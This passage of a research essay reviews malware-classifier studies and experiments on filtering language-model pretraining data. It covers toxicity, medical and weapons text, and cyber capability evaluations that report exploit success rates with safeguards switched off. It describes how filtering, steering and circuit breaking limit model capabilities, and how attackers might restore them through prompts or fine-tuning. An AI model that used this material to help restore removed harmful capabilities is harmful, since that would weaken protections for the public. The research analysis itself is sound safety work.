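The test set also contains 2,709 files from 75 malware families that are absent from the training set. When these were tested with the same harmless files, the classifier's PR AUC was 0.8992, compared with about 0.009 for guessing. Joyce and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects new versions of known families well but does worse on entirely new families. They give no ROC AUC for this test, so the size of the drop is unclear. Files from new families are evidently easier for the classifier to detect than files that evaded every antivirus product.

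### Concept drift

The files in EMBER2024's test set are at most 12 weeks newer than its training files. Over longer periods, classifiers lose accuracy as malware and ordinary software change, which researchers call concept drift.

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors were DREBIN, which Arp and colleagues also used, and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs. When they shuffled the apps from all five years before splitting them into training and test sets, the F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When they trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on each month of the next four years, the scores averaged 0.50 and 0.49. Shuffling lets a classifier train on an app from 2018 and then be tested on a related app from 2015, which is impossible in everyday use.

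DREBIN's average F1 score was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. In the first two years, its alarms stayed about as reliable, but it missed more and more malware. The decline was uneven, with a score of 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and 0.14 in the fourth.

Kan and colleagues also showed how an unrealistic test can hide drift. They trained a version of DeepDrebin on data that were 90% malicious. It scored 0.39 on later apps with a realistic 10% share of malware, but 0.84 on a test set that was 90% malicious, because that set had few harmless apps to flag by mistake. Drift was less pronounced in their Windows and PDF case studies than on Android.

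Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, extended the test to 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several kinds of classifier on apps from 2013. Boosted trees using static features had an average F1 score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025. Their ROC AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.84. The trees could still rank malicious apps above harmless ones fairly well, so some of the drop in F1 probably came from keeping a threshold that suited 2013.

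Harmless apps changed more than malicious ones over this period, especially in which functions call which others. Kamol and colleagues suggest that Android updates and new programming practices caused this. A classifier can therefore fail because ordinary software has changed, and knowing how to write an attack would not help with that.

Newly labeled files did help. Kamol and colleagues tried a method that picks 400 apps a month for labeling and then retrains the classifier. The classifier, which again used static features, had an F1 score of 0.87 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. A second method with the same number of labels scored only 0.21 on the later apps, so the benefit depends heavily on how a method uses the labels.

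### Naming families and behaviors

Defenders often want to know more about a file than whether it is malicious. Joyce and colleagues trained further classifiers to predict a malicious file's family and other traits, using labels they derived from antivirus results. The F1 scores below give each family or trait equal weight, however rare it is.

| What the classifier predicts | Possible answers | Average F1 score |
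|---|---|---|
| Group behind the attack | 6 | 0.58 |
| Vulnerability that the file exploits | 46 | 0.51 |
| Malware family | 2,358 | 0.44 |
| File property | 20 | 0.35 |
| Packer | 32 | 0.25 |
| Behavior, such as acting as ransomware | 92 | 0.13 |

The family classifier named the right family for 67.97% of the test files. It did much better on common families than on rare ones, so its average F1 score is lower. Twelve families account for about a third of EMBER2024's malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Joyce and colleagues attribute the weak results on small families mainly to a lack of training data. Some errors were unavoidable because the classifier cannot name a family absent from its training set.

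The behavior classifiers found about half of the files with a given behavior, but only about one in ten of their alarms was correct. The true precision may be higher. Joyce and colleagues note that some files lack labels because the antivirus results contain too little information, so an alarm can count as false even though the file has the behavior.

In *MalGen*, Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier can recognize known behaviors in an unfamiliar malware family. They adapted MalConv to predict behaviors such as injecting code into another program. Its score was the average of the share of behaviors it found and the share of absent behaviors it correctly ruled out, so guessing would score about 50%. It scored 81.4% when the training data included files from every family. When they held back one of the seven families for testing, the score fell to 60.5%, and the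 share of behaviors it found fell from 73% to 40%.

Smith and colleagues also found that, by their measures, almost all the files in the held-back families were outliers relative to the training files. They recommend that a classifier return "I do not know" in such cases and pass the file to an analyst. They also doubt that the classifier learns the behaviors themselves rather than patterns that happen to accompany them.

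### Work that a verdict leaves undone

Even if a classifier's verdicts were always correct, analysts would still have to explain what a file does so that the victim can repair the damage. They may also have to judge intent, since an IT department and a spy can use similar software to control a computer remotely. They also write rules to detect related files. A single score provides none of this, and much of it requires reading the program's code.

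In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* described a language-model agent that does some of this work. The agent uses decompilers, which reconstruct readable code from a finished program, and summarizes the program's important functions. It records the evidence for each claim and writes a report with a verdict. A separate tool checks the claims against that evidence and statements from Microsoft's malware analysts. In a report on a program that shuts down antivirus software, the agent mistook another function for a defense against analysis, and the checking tool flagged the claim as unsupported.

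On a public collection of Windows drivers, which are programs that let the operating system control hardware, Project Ire caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. It caught only 26% of the malware in this set and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious, but these rates imply that more than half of all the files in the set were malicious. The 89% figure would be lower in a more ordinary mix with a smaller share of malware.

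According to Microsoft, no program can compute whether a file is truly malicious, so only expert review can confirm the agent's answers. Many behaviors are ambiguous, and an expert has to weigh them together. Experts can also be wrong. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, mentions several cases in which the agent disagreed with a human expert and was right.

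*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests language models on similar work without giving them tools. It includes 609 multiple-choice questions, written with help from a language model and human reviewers, about reports from running malware in a sandbox. A question can have several correct answers, and a model had to pick all of them and no others. Leading models answered 23–34% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.63% for guessing. On 588 questions about written reports on attackers and their methods, they answered 43–53% correctly, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

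Models that reason at length before answering are much better than others at programming and mathematics, but Deason and colleagues found no comparable advantage on these questions. They suspect that such models have had too little training on security analysis. The models' general programming skill, which writing malware requires, did not make them equally good at interpreting malware. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

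### Missing data or missing skill?

The best evidence that understanding attackers helps comes from Trident, the system that combines boosted trees with detection rules written by Gemini. Saul and colleagues trained its parts on files that appeared by September 2019 and tested them on files from the following 12 months. The table shows how much new-family malware two of those parts missed in four of the months. Gemini made the decision itself when the rules gave no clear answer.

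| Month | New families' share of malware | Missed by boosted trees | Missed by rules and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 50.3% | 24.1% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| May 2020 | 12.7% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 27.0% | 16.8% |

The rules did better than the trees on new families in 11 of the 12 months, though sometimes only slightly. They also held up better on families from the training data, missing 3–6% of that malware in the last two months, compared with 14–15% for the trees.

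The fynloski family first appeared four months after the training period. The trees gave one of its files a score of 0.36, well below the threshold. Several rules flagged the file because it behaved like malware from three older families. Even a routine update can accidentally change a file's static features. Behavior is harder to change, so rules based on it stay useful longer.

Classifiers trained on records of behavior can still lose accuracy over time. Other classifiers that Saul and colleagues trained on the same sandbox reports became less accurate in the second half of the year, while the accuracy of Gemini's rules held steady. Saul and colleagues attribute this to the general knowledge Gemini used in its rules. In Kamol and colleagues' Android tests, boosted trees with behavioral features did worse on apps from 2018 onward than trees with static features.

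Gemini might also have read about these malware families during its training, which ended years after they appeared. To check this, Saul and colleagues had a newer version of Gemini write rules from malware first seen in 2026, after that version's training data ended. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 other malicious files from that year, close to the 94.2% in the main experiment. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although this test included no new harmless files.

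Fresh data brought almost the same benefit as the rules. When Saul and colleagues retrained the boosted trees every month with 1% of the previous month's labeled files (roughly 66 files), the trees caught 95.8% of the malware over the year, up from 93.6% without retraining. Trident caught 96.4% with no new labels. Knowledge of malicious behavior reduced the need for new examples, which is valuable because experts have to label them, but the retrained trees nearly matched Trident without that knowledge.

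People with more experience of malware are also better at classifying it. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) had 38 experts and 72 novices classify 20 files in an online game. Each file's report started blank, and players gave up points to reveal parts of it, such as network activity or the program's imports. Experts were faster and more accurate than novices, and they looked at more evidence before declaring a file harmless.

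Aonzo and colleagues found that two machine learning models did about as well as the average expert when they could use the full reports, but worse than guessing when limited to the parts that experts had chosen. The experts relied mostly on what a program did when it ran, while the models depended more on static features. Experts can evidently draw conclusions from evidence that a classifier cannot use. But the study compared levels of experience in analyzing malware, so we can't tell from it whether being able to write malware helped.

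The SANS Internet Storm Center's claim that defenders must know attackers' techniques and tools fits these results better than the claim that they must be able to carry out attacks. For example, a rule that flags programs that hide files in an unusual place encodes knowledge of a technique but contains no code for hiding files.

Smith and colleagues came closer to testing whether producing malware helps detect it. They trained two generative models on malware and added the output to their behavior classifier's training data to see whether the classifier would do better on unfamiliar families. In an early experiment, output from the better model raised the share of behaviors found from 32% to 52%, but overall accuracy fell because the classifier also reported more behaviors that were not there. In a later experiment, averaged over 10 runs, that model raised the overall score from 60.5% to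 63.8%. Duplicating existing files from the smaller families gave the same score, and the other model gave no improvement.

The generated samples were only 4,096 bytes long and were not working programs, so the experiment doesn't show what a system that writes real malware could add. Such a system could supply examples of attacks that nobody has carried out yet, and a classifier might learn to detect them. The classifier would still learn from examples and would not need to be able to write them itself.

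Offensive knowledge could also help improve the sandbox. Trident's rules mostly missed malware with sparse sandbox reports, and nobody can judge a program by behavior that its report doesn't contain, however much they know about attacks. But someone who knows how malware detects a sandbox can build one that is harder to detect, which would give the same rules more behavior to work with.

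## Can a language model still recognize harmful content after that content is filtered from its training?

Malware classifiers need exposure to malicious files, so filtering such material out of a language model's pretraining text could remove its ability to recognize attacks as well as produce them. Studies have tested whether recognition survives filtering for offensive language and for medicine, with different results. None of them filtered material about cyberattacks, so applying their findings to malware is an inference.

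### How a filter works

A filter is a classifier that developers run over the training text before training the model. The simplest kind, document filtering, removes whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* describes a two-step version designed to remove text related to biological weapons. Software first checks every document against a list of key terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the software keeps them without further checks. A small neural network then estimates how likely each remaining document is to belong to the forget domain, the subject developers don't want the model to learn. The software discards documents that score above a threshold.

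The filtering network learned from 198,184 labeled documents, some of them from the forget domain. Much like a malware classifier, such a filter trains on harmful material so that it can recognize more, and it outputs only a score. Somebody still has to collect and label the harmful material, but a smaller, separate model trains on it instead of the language model.

Like malware classifiers, filters can also miss harmful content and remove harmless content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for pretraining text, describes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters kept, although two other safety classifiers rated it unsafe. One of the audit's annotators argued against removing a different sentence because people with a medical condition would lose health information.

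Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only a small part of each document is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents their document filter removed weren't medical. Keeping such mixed documents is also a problem, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from short quotations in those pages.

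Token filtering handles each fragment of a document separately. Pretraining normally corrects the model's prediction of every token. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse replaced the catheter before lunch," and the filter marks "replaced the catheter" as medical. In loss masking, one version of token filtering, the model still receives the whole sentence, but pretraining doesn't correct its predictions of those three words. The other version, removal, also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

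Identifying medical tokens requires context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malware. Rathi and Radford's classifier therefore uses the text on both sides of each token. They built it from two small language models, one for each direction, pretrained on text that was half medical articles. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents. The classifier had far more exposure to medicine than the models whose training text it filtered, and its two components had learned to predict medical text.

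When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting a lower threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text but also a lot of ordinary text. Making up for the lost material then takes a larger model and more computation.

In practice, developers' filters often have narrower aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data among the material removed from the pretraining text of Beam, a recent language model. It mentions detection tailored to individual harms only as a future plan.

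### Anthropic's weapons-data experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested filtering on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding such text. They had no labeled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it that doesn't refuse harmful requests answered questions about weapons.

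The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, which had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole training text. Another method relied directly on the ability to produce harmful text. Chen and colleagues prepared a model that was good at predicting documents about weapons, then flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This method scored lower than the other two.

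They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents each. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. Accuracy on other subjects did not drop significantly. Since the unfiltered model did only a little better than guessing, the filter had little knowledge to remove, and the result is weak evidence about larger models.

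A high F1 score poorly predicted how well a filter would work. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgment as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. Early malware classifiers similarly scored high on files from familiar sources and much lower on files from elsewhere.

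The experiment measured what the filtered model knew about weapons. It didn't test whether the model could still recognize a document about them.

### What removing toxic text costs

The studies that directly tested recognition are about toxic text, which roughly means rude, hateful or threatening language. Earlier work looked mainly at what models write. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed web documents that Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, scored as highly toxic. They then gave each model toxic prompts and had it continue each one 25 times. The unfiltered model wrote something toxic at least once for 87% of the prompts. The model with the strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, did so for 41%. The filtered models were also worse at predicting text about and by marginalized groups.

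In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured models' ability both to produce and to recognize toxic text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. Some versions left out documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, while an inverse filter removed the least toxic documents. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. The table averages the ROC AUC over their four test sets. Its last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

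| Training text | Text kept | Recognition (ROC AUC) | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.889 | 84.6% | 41.8% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 0.875 | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.873 | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.843 | 55.0% | 19.8% |
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | 0.901 | 87.8% | 49.6% |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output after harmless prompts, but it also made the model worse at recognizing toxicity. The average ROC AUC, the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one, fell from about 0.89 to about 0.84. Most of the loss came from examples written to fool classifiers. On the hardest set of these, the ROC AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.756, while on a set of subtler machine-written examples it fell only from 0.911 to 0.902.

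The filtered models had less text to learn from, which might explain part of the loss. But when Longpre and colleagues instead used a filter for low-quality text that removed more than half the collection, recognition improved slightly. The inverse filter is further evidence that the toxic text itself mattered. The model trained with it recognized toxicity best on all four test sets and also wrote the most toxic text.

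The filtered models could still recognize harmful content, since even the lowest average in the table is far above chance. However, they did worse than the unfiltered models even though all the models were trained on labeled examples of the task before the test.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic content to training data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text, and the models detected toxicity better as that share grew.

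To find out why, Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a text, so it works well here only if those numbers already separate toxic text from other text. On average, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The increase was larger in some parts of the network, which are the most useful parts for controlling what the model writes.

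Steering controls a model's output by shifting some of its internal numbers away from the direction that the probes associate with toxicity. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. Weak steering lowered the first model's score to 16.3, but the clean model's only to 36.3. The steering had little effect on how well either model predicted ordinary text. Instructions to avoid toxic language and further training on an AI model's preferences between answers also worked better on the model trained with 4chan text. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

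Li and colleagues found that exposure to toxic text in training improved a model's recognition of toxicity and increased its toxic output, but the better recognition made that output easier to suppress. They attribute this to the way networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. If a concept is rare in the training text, its representation tends to overlap more with unrelated ones, and steering against it disturbs those as well. In a very small network trained on artificial data, the overlap shrank as they added examples of the rare concept. Developers who filter out all toxic text therefore lose some of their ability to suppress toxic output.

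### Recognizing medical text without learning medicine

Rathi and Radford viewed filtering more favorably. Token removal eliminated most of their models' medical ability. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did about as badly as one trained with 1/30. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one, when asked how adults get botulism, answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to it. Their scores outside medicine and biology did not change noticeably.

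Language models could still tell medical text from other text after medical content was filtered from their training data. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes were only slightly less accurate on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering generalized poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

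Rathi and Radford got a different result from a finer test, in which they fitted probes to separate texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, although they could still tell either subject from non-medical text. Probes on document-filtered models did better than those on token-filtered models, possibly because the documents the filter kept still contained scattered medical passages.

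Rathi and Radford suggest that recognizing a removed subject means separating the kind of text a model has trained on from the kind it hasn't. This is easy because everything in the removed subject is unfamiliar, but telling two unfamiliar subjects apart is much harder. Similarly, someone who reads only English can see that a page of Finnish or Hungarian isn't English, but may not know which of the two it is.

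The same explanation accounts for the toxicity results. Toxic text consists largely of ordinary words in hostile combinations. A model trained on filtered text has still learned most of those words from other documents, so unfamiliarity does little to help it recognize an insult.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The finer test covered only models with 61 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The gap in recognizing medical text closed as the models grew, and the gap in telling medical subjects apart might close too. A probe also leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show what the model could learn with further training.

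*Deep Ignorance* distinguishes instead between knowledge and behavioral tendencies. Filtering suppressed its models' knowledge of biological threats, while other researchers found that filtering out toxic text could leave models no better at resisting certain attacks. The team suspects that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts. Both this explanation and Rathi and Radford's could be right, since theirs concerns what a model can recognize rather than what it will produce.

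### From medicine to malware

In computer security, "Is this about hacking?" is a coarse question and "Is this program malicious?" is a fine one. If Rathi and Radford's explanation carries over, a model whose developers filtered out text about attacks could probably still answer the coarse question. Developers could then train it to refuse requests about hacking or pass them to a person. The ability to answer the coarse question would be much less useful to an antivirus company, which needs to know which programs to block.

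Whether the fine question resembles the toxicity case or the medical one depends on what the filter removes. If it removes only malicious code, malware is like toxic text, because malicious programs use the same kinds of instructions and request the same operating-system functions as ordinary software. For example, the invented ransomware and backup programs in the section on dynamic classifiers read, wrote and deleted the same number of files and differed only in the order. Neither program would contain anything unfamiliar to a model that had learned from plenty of ordinary code.

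If the filter removes nearly everything about security, the model would have to distinguish malware from antivirus software and penetration testers' tools when all three are unfamiliar to it. Even classifiers with full exposure to malware can struggle with this, as Kaya and colleagues found with updates to Microsoft's own antivirus software.

The loss might be smaller than these comparisons suggest, because malware detection relies heavily on surface clues such as a checksum of zero. A carefully targeted filter would keep most text about programming and file formats, so a filtered model could still know what a checksum is. It might not know that a checksum of zero is more common in malware, but it could learn that from labeled samples.

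### Supplying the missing material later

EMBER2024's classifier learned to recognize malware from labeled files alone. A language model that saw no malware in pretraining might likewise learn to recognize it from samples supplied later, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* tested how well filtered models use information in the prompt. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts to answer unaided but easy with the abstract. The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still use the knowledge that filtering had removed when it was given to them.

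By analogy, a model with no exposure to malware might be able to judge a new program if the prompt contained labeled samples or a description of how ransomware behaves. This goes well beyond the experiment, and not only because the subject differs. Finding an answer in a passage is easier than inferring from examples what separates malicious programs from harmless ones. A prompt can also hold far fewer samples than the 1.3 million malicious files in EMBER2024's training set. A written description of suspicious behavior would probably be more useful than the files themselves, because it is short and states the relevant pattern directly.

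Attackers could supply information in the same way. The team found that circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped models from using the abstracts. If applied to malware, it would presumably also stop them from using a defender's samples. The team suggests that a company running a model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive information. This isn't possible for a model that anyone can download. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a removed subject from a few examples in a prompt, or from the few documents that slip past the filter.

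Fine-tuning can use far more samples than a prompt. Balan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned language models on tens of thousands of labeled lists of API calls. Developers could also set up the training to correct only the model's verdict on each program. The model would then read the program's code without being trained to predict it, much as in loss masking. In principle, the model would see more malware and get better at recognizing it, but get little training in writing it.

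Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the separation between recognizing harmful content and producing it would be imperfect. They measured how much medical text it took to restore a filtered model's ability to predict such text. A model trained with loss masking, which had received medical text only as input, needed about a quarter as much as a model trained with that text removed, so the input seems to have taught it something.

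Making a model resist retraining by attackers may also make the model harder for defenders to teach. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by interrupting pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring that ability in a model with a billion parameters then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. These experiments measured how hard it is to restore knowledge, but recognition may be easier to restore because a malware verdict often depends on only a few features of a file.

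## Does cyber filtering remove exposure to attacks or the ability to carry them out?

A pretraining filter directly removes a model's exposure to attacks, but it removes the ability to carry them out only to the extent that the ability depended on the removed text. How much attackers and defenders each lose depends on what the filter catches.

### What a cyber filter catches

Filters select text by its subject or wording, not by what someone could do with it. For example, a filter that looks for key terms would remove a detection rule with a note on how one family of ransomware behaves, because it mentions ransomware. The filter might keep the uncommented source code of a working ransomware program, which looks like ordinary code for reading and writing files, and it would keep a tutorial on encrypting files for a backup program. An attacker would learn the most from the source code, and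 possibly more from the tutorial than from the detection rule.

A neural network filter could do better, but only by making the same fine distinction between malicious and harmless code that is hard for malware detectors to make.

The table sorts the kinds of material a cyber filter might remove. The ratings are inferences from what each kind contains, not experimental results.

| Material | Help with recognition | Help with production |
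|---|---|---|
| Source code of working malware and exploits | Some, but it includes no harmless programs for comparison | A lot, because a model that learns to predict the code learns to write it |
| Reports of vulnerabilities | Some, mainly for identifying attacks on known flaws | Some to a lot, depending on how much detail they give |
| Analyses of malware | A lot, because they explain which behavior is suspicious and why | Some, because they describe techniques but rarely include a complete program |
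| Detection rules | A lot, because they state the patterns directly | Little, though they tell an attacker what to avoid |
| Labeled feature vectors | A lot, if there are enough of them | Almost none |

Filtering only working attack code out of the training data would remove the material that most helps a model write attacks and keep most of what helps it recognize them. A filter based on vocabulary may do nearly the opposite, because defenders name the attacks they write about, which fills their analyses and detection rules with the terms the filter looks for.

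Vulnerability reports are the hardest to sort. A programmer rarely needs to know about a particular flaw in somebody else's software, but an attacker can use the report against computers whose owners have not installed the fix. An analyst investigating a break-in needs the same report to work out how the attacker got in. Filtering also has no effect on flaws that appear after a model's training data end, because any model has to learn about those from its prompt or from the web.

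Besides attack code, a broad filter might remove descriptions of common types of programming flaws, operating systems' protections against exploits, and security tools such as antivirus software and reverse-engineering programs. Malware analysts need many of those tools. Project Ire, Microsoft's malware-analyzing agent, relies on decompilers, and a model that had never seen text about decompilers would have to learn from their manuals before it could do similar work.

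A broad filter could also make ordinary software less safe. A model that knows nothing about common flaws is likely to write them into its programs, and attackers can use them to take over the computers that run those programs. Developers could have the model warn users that its code may be unsafe, but people in a hurry would often ignore the warning.

Someone who favors filtering could reply that writing safe code takes different knowledge from exploiting unsafe code. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how an attacker turns a mistake into an exploit, and most operating system protections work without any effort from them. A filter could therefore keep advice on safe programming and remove exploit techniques. Removing examples of unsafe code might also help a model write safe code, if a model trained on them tends to copy them.

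This reply is convincing for writing new code but less so for maintaining old code. A company with hundreds of known flaws in its software has to decide which to fix first, and that depends partly on which ones an attacker could exploit. A model that has never learned how exploits work would be worse at ranking them.

### Cyber skill without cyber training

The system cards that AI developers publish to describe new models' abilities and risks offer some evidence on where offensive ability comes from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. According to the business news site Quartz (2026), Anthropic had also withheld cyber-focused training from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8.

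The card compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on several tests. The company switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure ability rather than willingness.

The first test draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The model receives about 830 starting points in 228 projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. The model scores 0.2 for an input that causes a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of which instructions the program runs next.

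In the second test, the model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into a working exploit. The test leaves out some of the browser's defenses. The third test, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The fourth, CyScenarioBench, simulates attacks with many dependent steps.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
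|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox | Trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox | Trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

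The comparison between the two Opus models is more informative, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. Opus 5 crashed twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 and built six times as many working Firefox exploits, so the ability to produce attacks can evidently grow a great deal without targeted practice. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument that offensive ability comes largely from general reasoning and coding skill. But Opus 5 may also have trained on more or newer security text, so general skill is not the only possible cause.

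Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 in the first and third rows and was well behind in the second and fourth. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good at identifying vulnerabilities but weaker at developing exploits. This comparison is easier to misread as evidence that leaving out cyber training keeps defensive skill and removes offensive skill.

The tests do not show whether a model can detect attacks without being able to produce them, because none of them asked a model to tell an attack from something harmless. To count as finding a flaw in the OSS-Fuzz test, a model had to make an input that crashed the program, which is already a simple form of production. In the Firefox test, the model received the crashes at the start, so partial control measures progress toward an exploit, not the ability to find flaws. The tests measured how far a model could get in producing an attack, and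 the models differed more at the later stages.

The gap is also much smaller in some tests. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 built three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks. That version completed the whole attack on one network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside.

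Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their cyber training, so even a consistent gap between them would not show the effect of Anthropic's decision to leave out practice on security tasks. That practice would normally come after pretraining, so leaving it out is different from filtering the pretraining data. The card's account of the training data mentions removing duplicates and using classification to clean the text, but not removing material about attacks. If the model read the usual range of public writing on security, it had plenty of exposure to attacks. Its scores are therefore some evidence of what a model can do without practicing attacks, but little evidence of what it could do without having read about them.

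Newer models have since closed the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from early September 2026, reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it matched or exceeded both models on every cyber evaluation in the card. If Anthropic also withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5, the omission delayed the Opus models' cyber progress by about two months at most. Otherwise, the result isn't evidence about the effect of withholding that training.

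Anthropic had earlier tried a more direct approach. It says in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while sparing others. The announcement does not report how much difference this made or describe the method, so it is unclear whether filtering was involved. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model then, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show whether the experiment worked.

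### What cyber knowledge tests measure

Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from models usually measure the result with multiple-choice questions. The standard set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions with four options each. A model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should get about 25% of them right by guessing.

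Some WMDP-Cyber questions test harmless knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) had people read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 of them, about 16%, were of this kind. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files. If the sample is representative, about 310 of the 1,987 questions test harmless knowledge.

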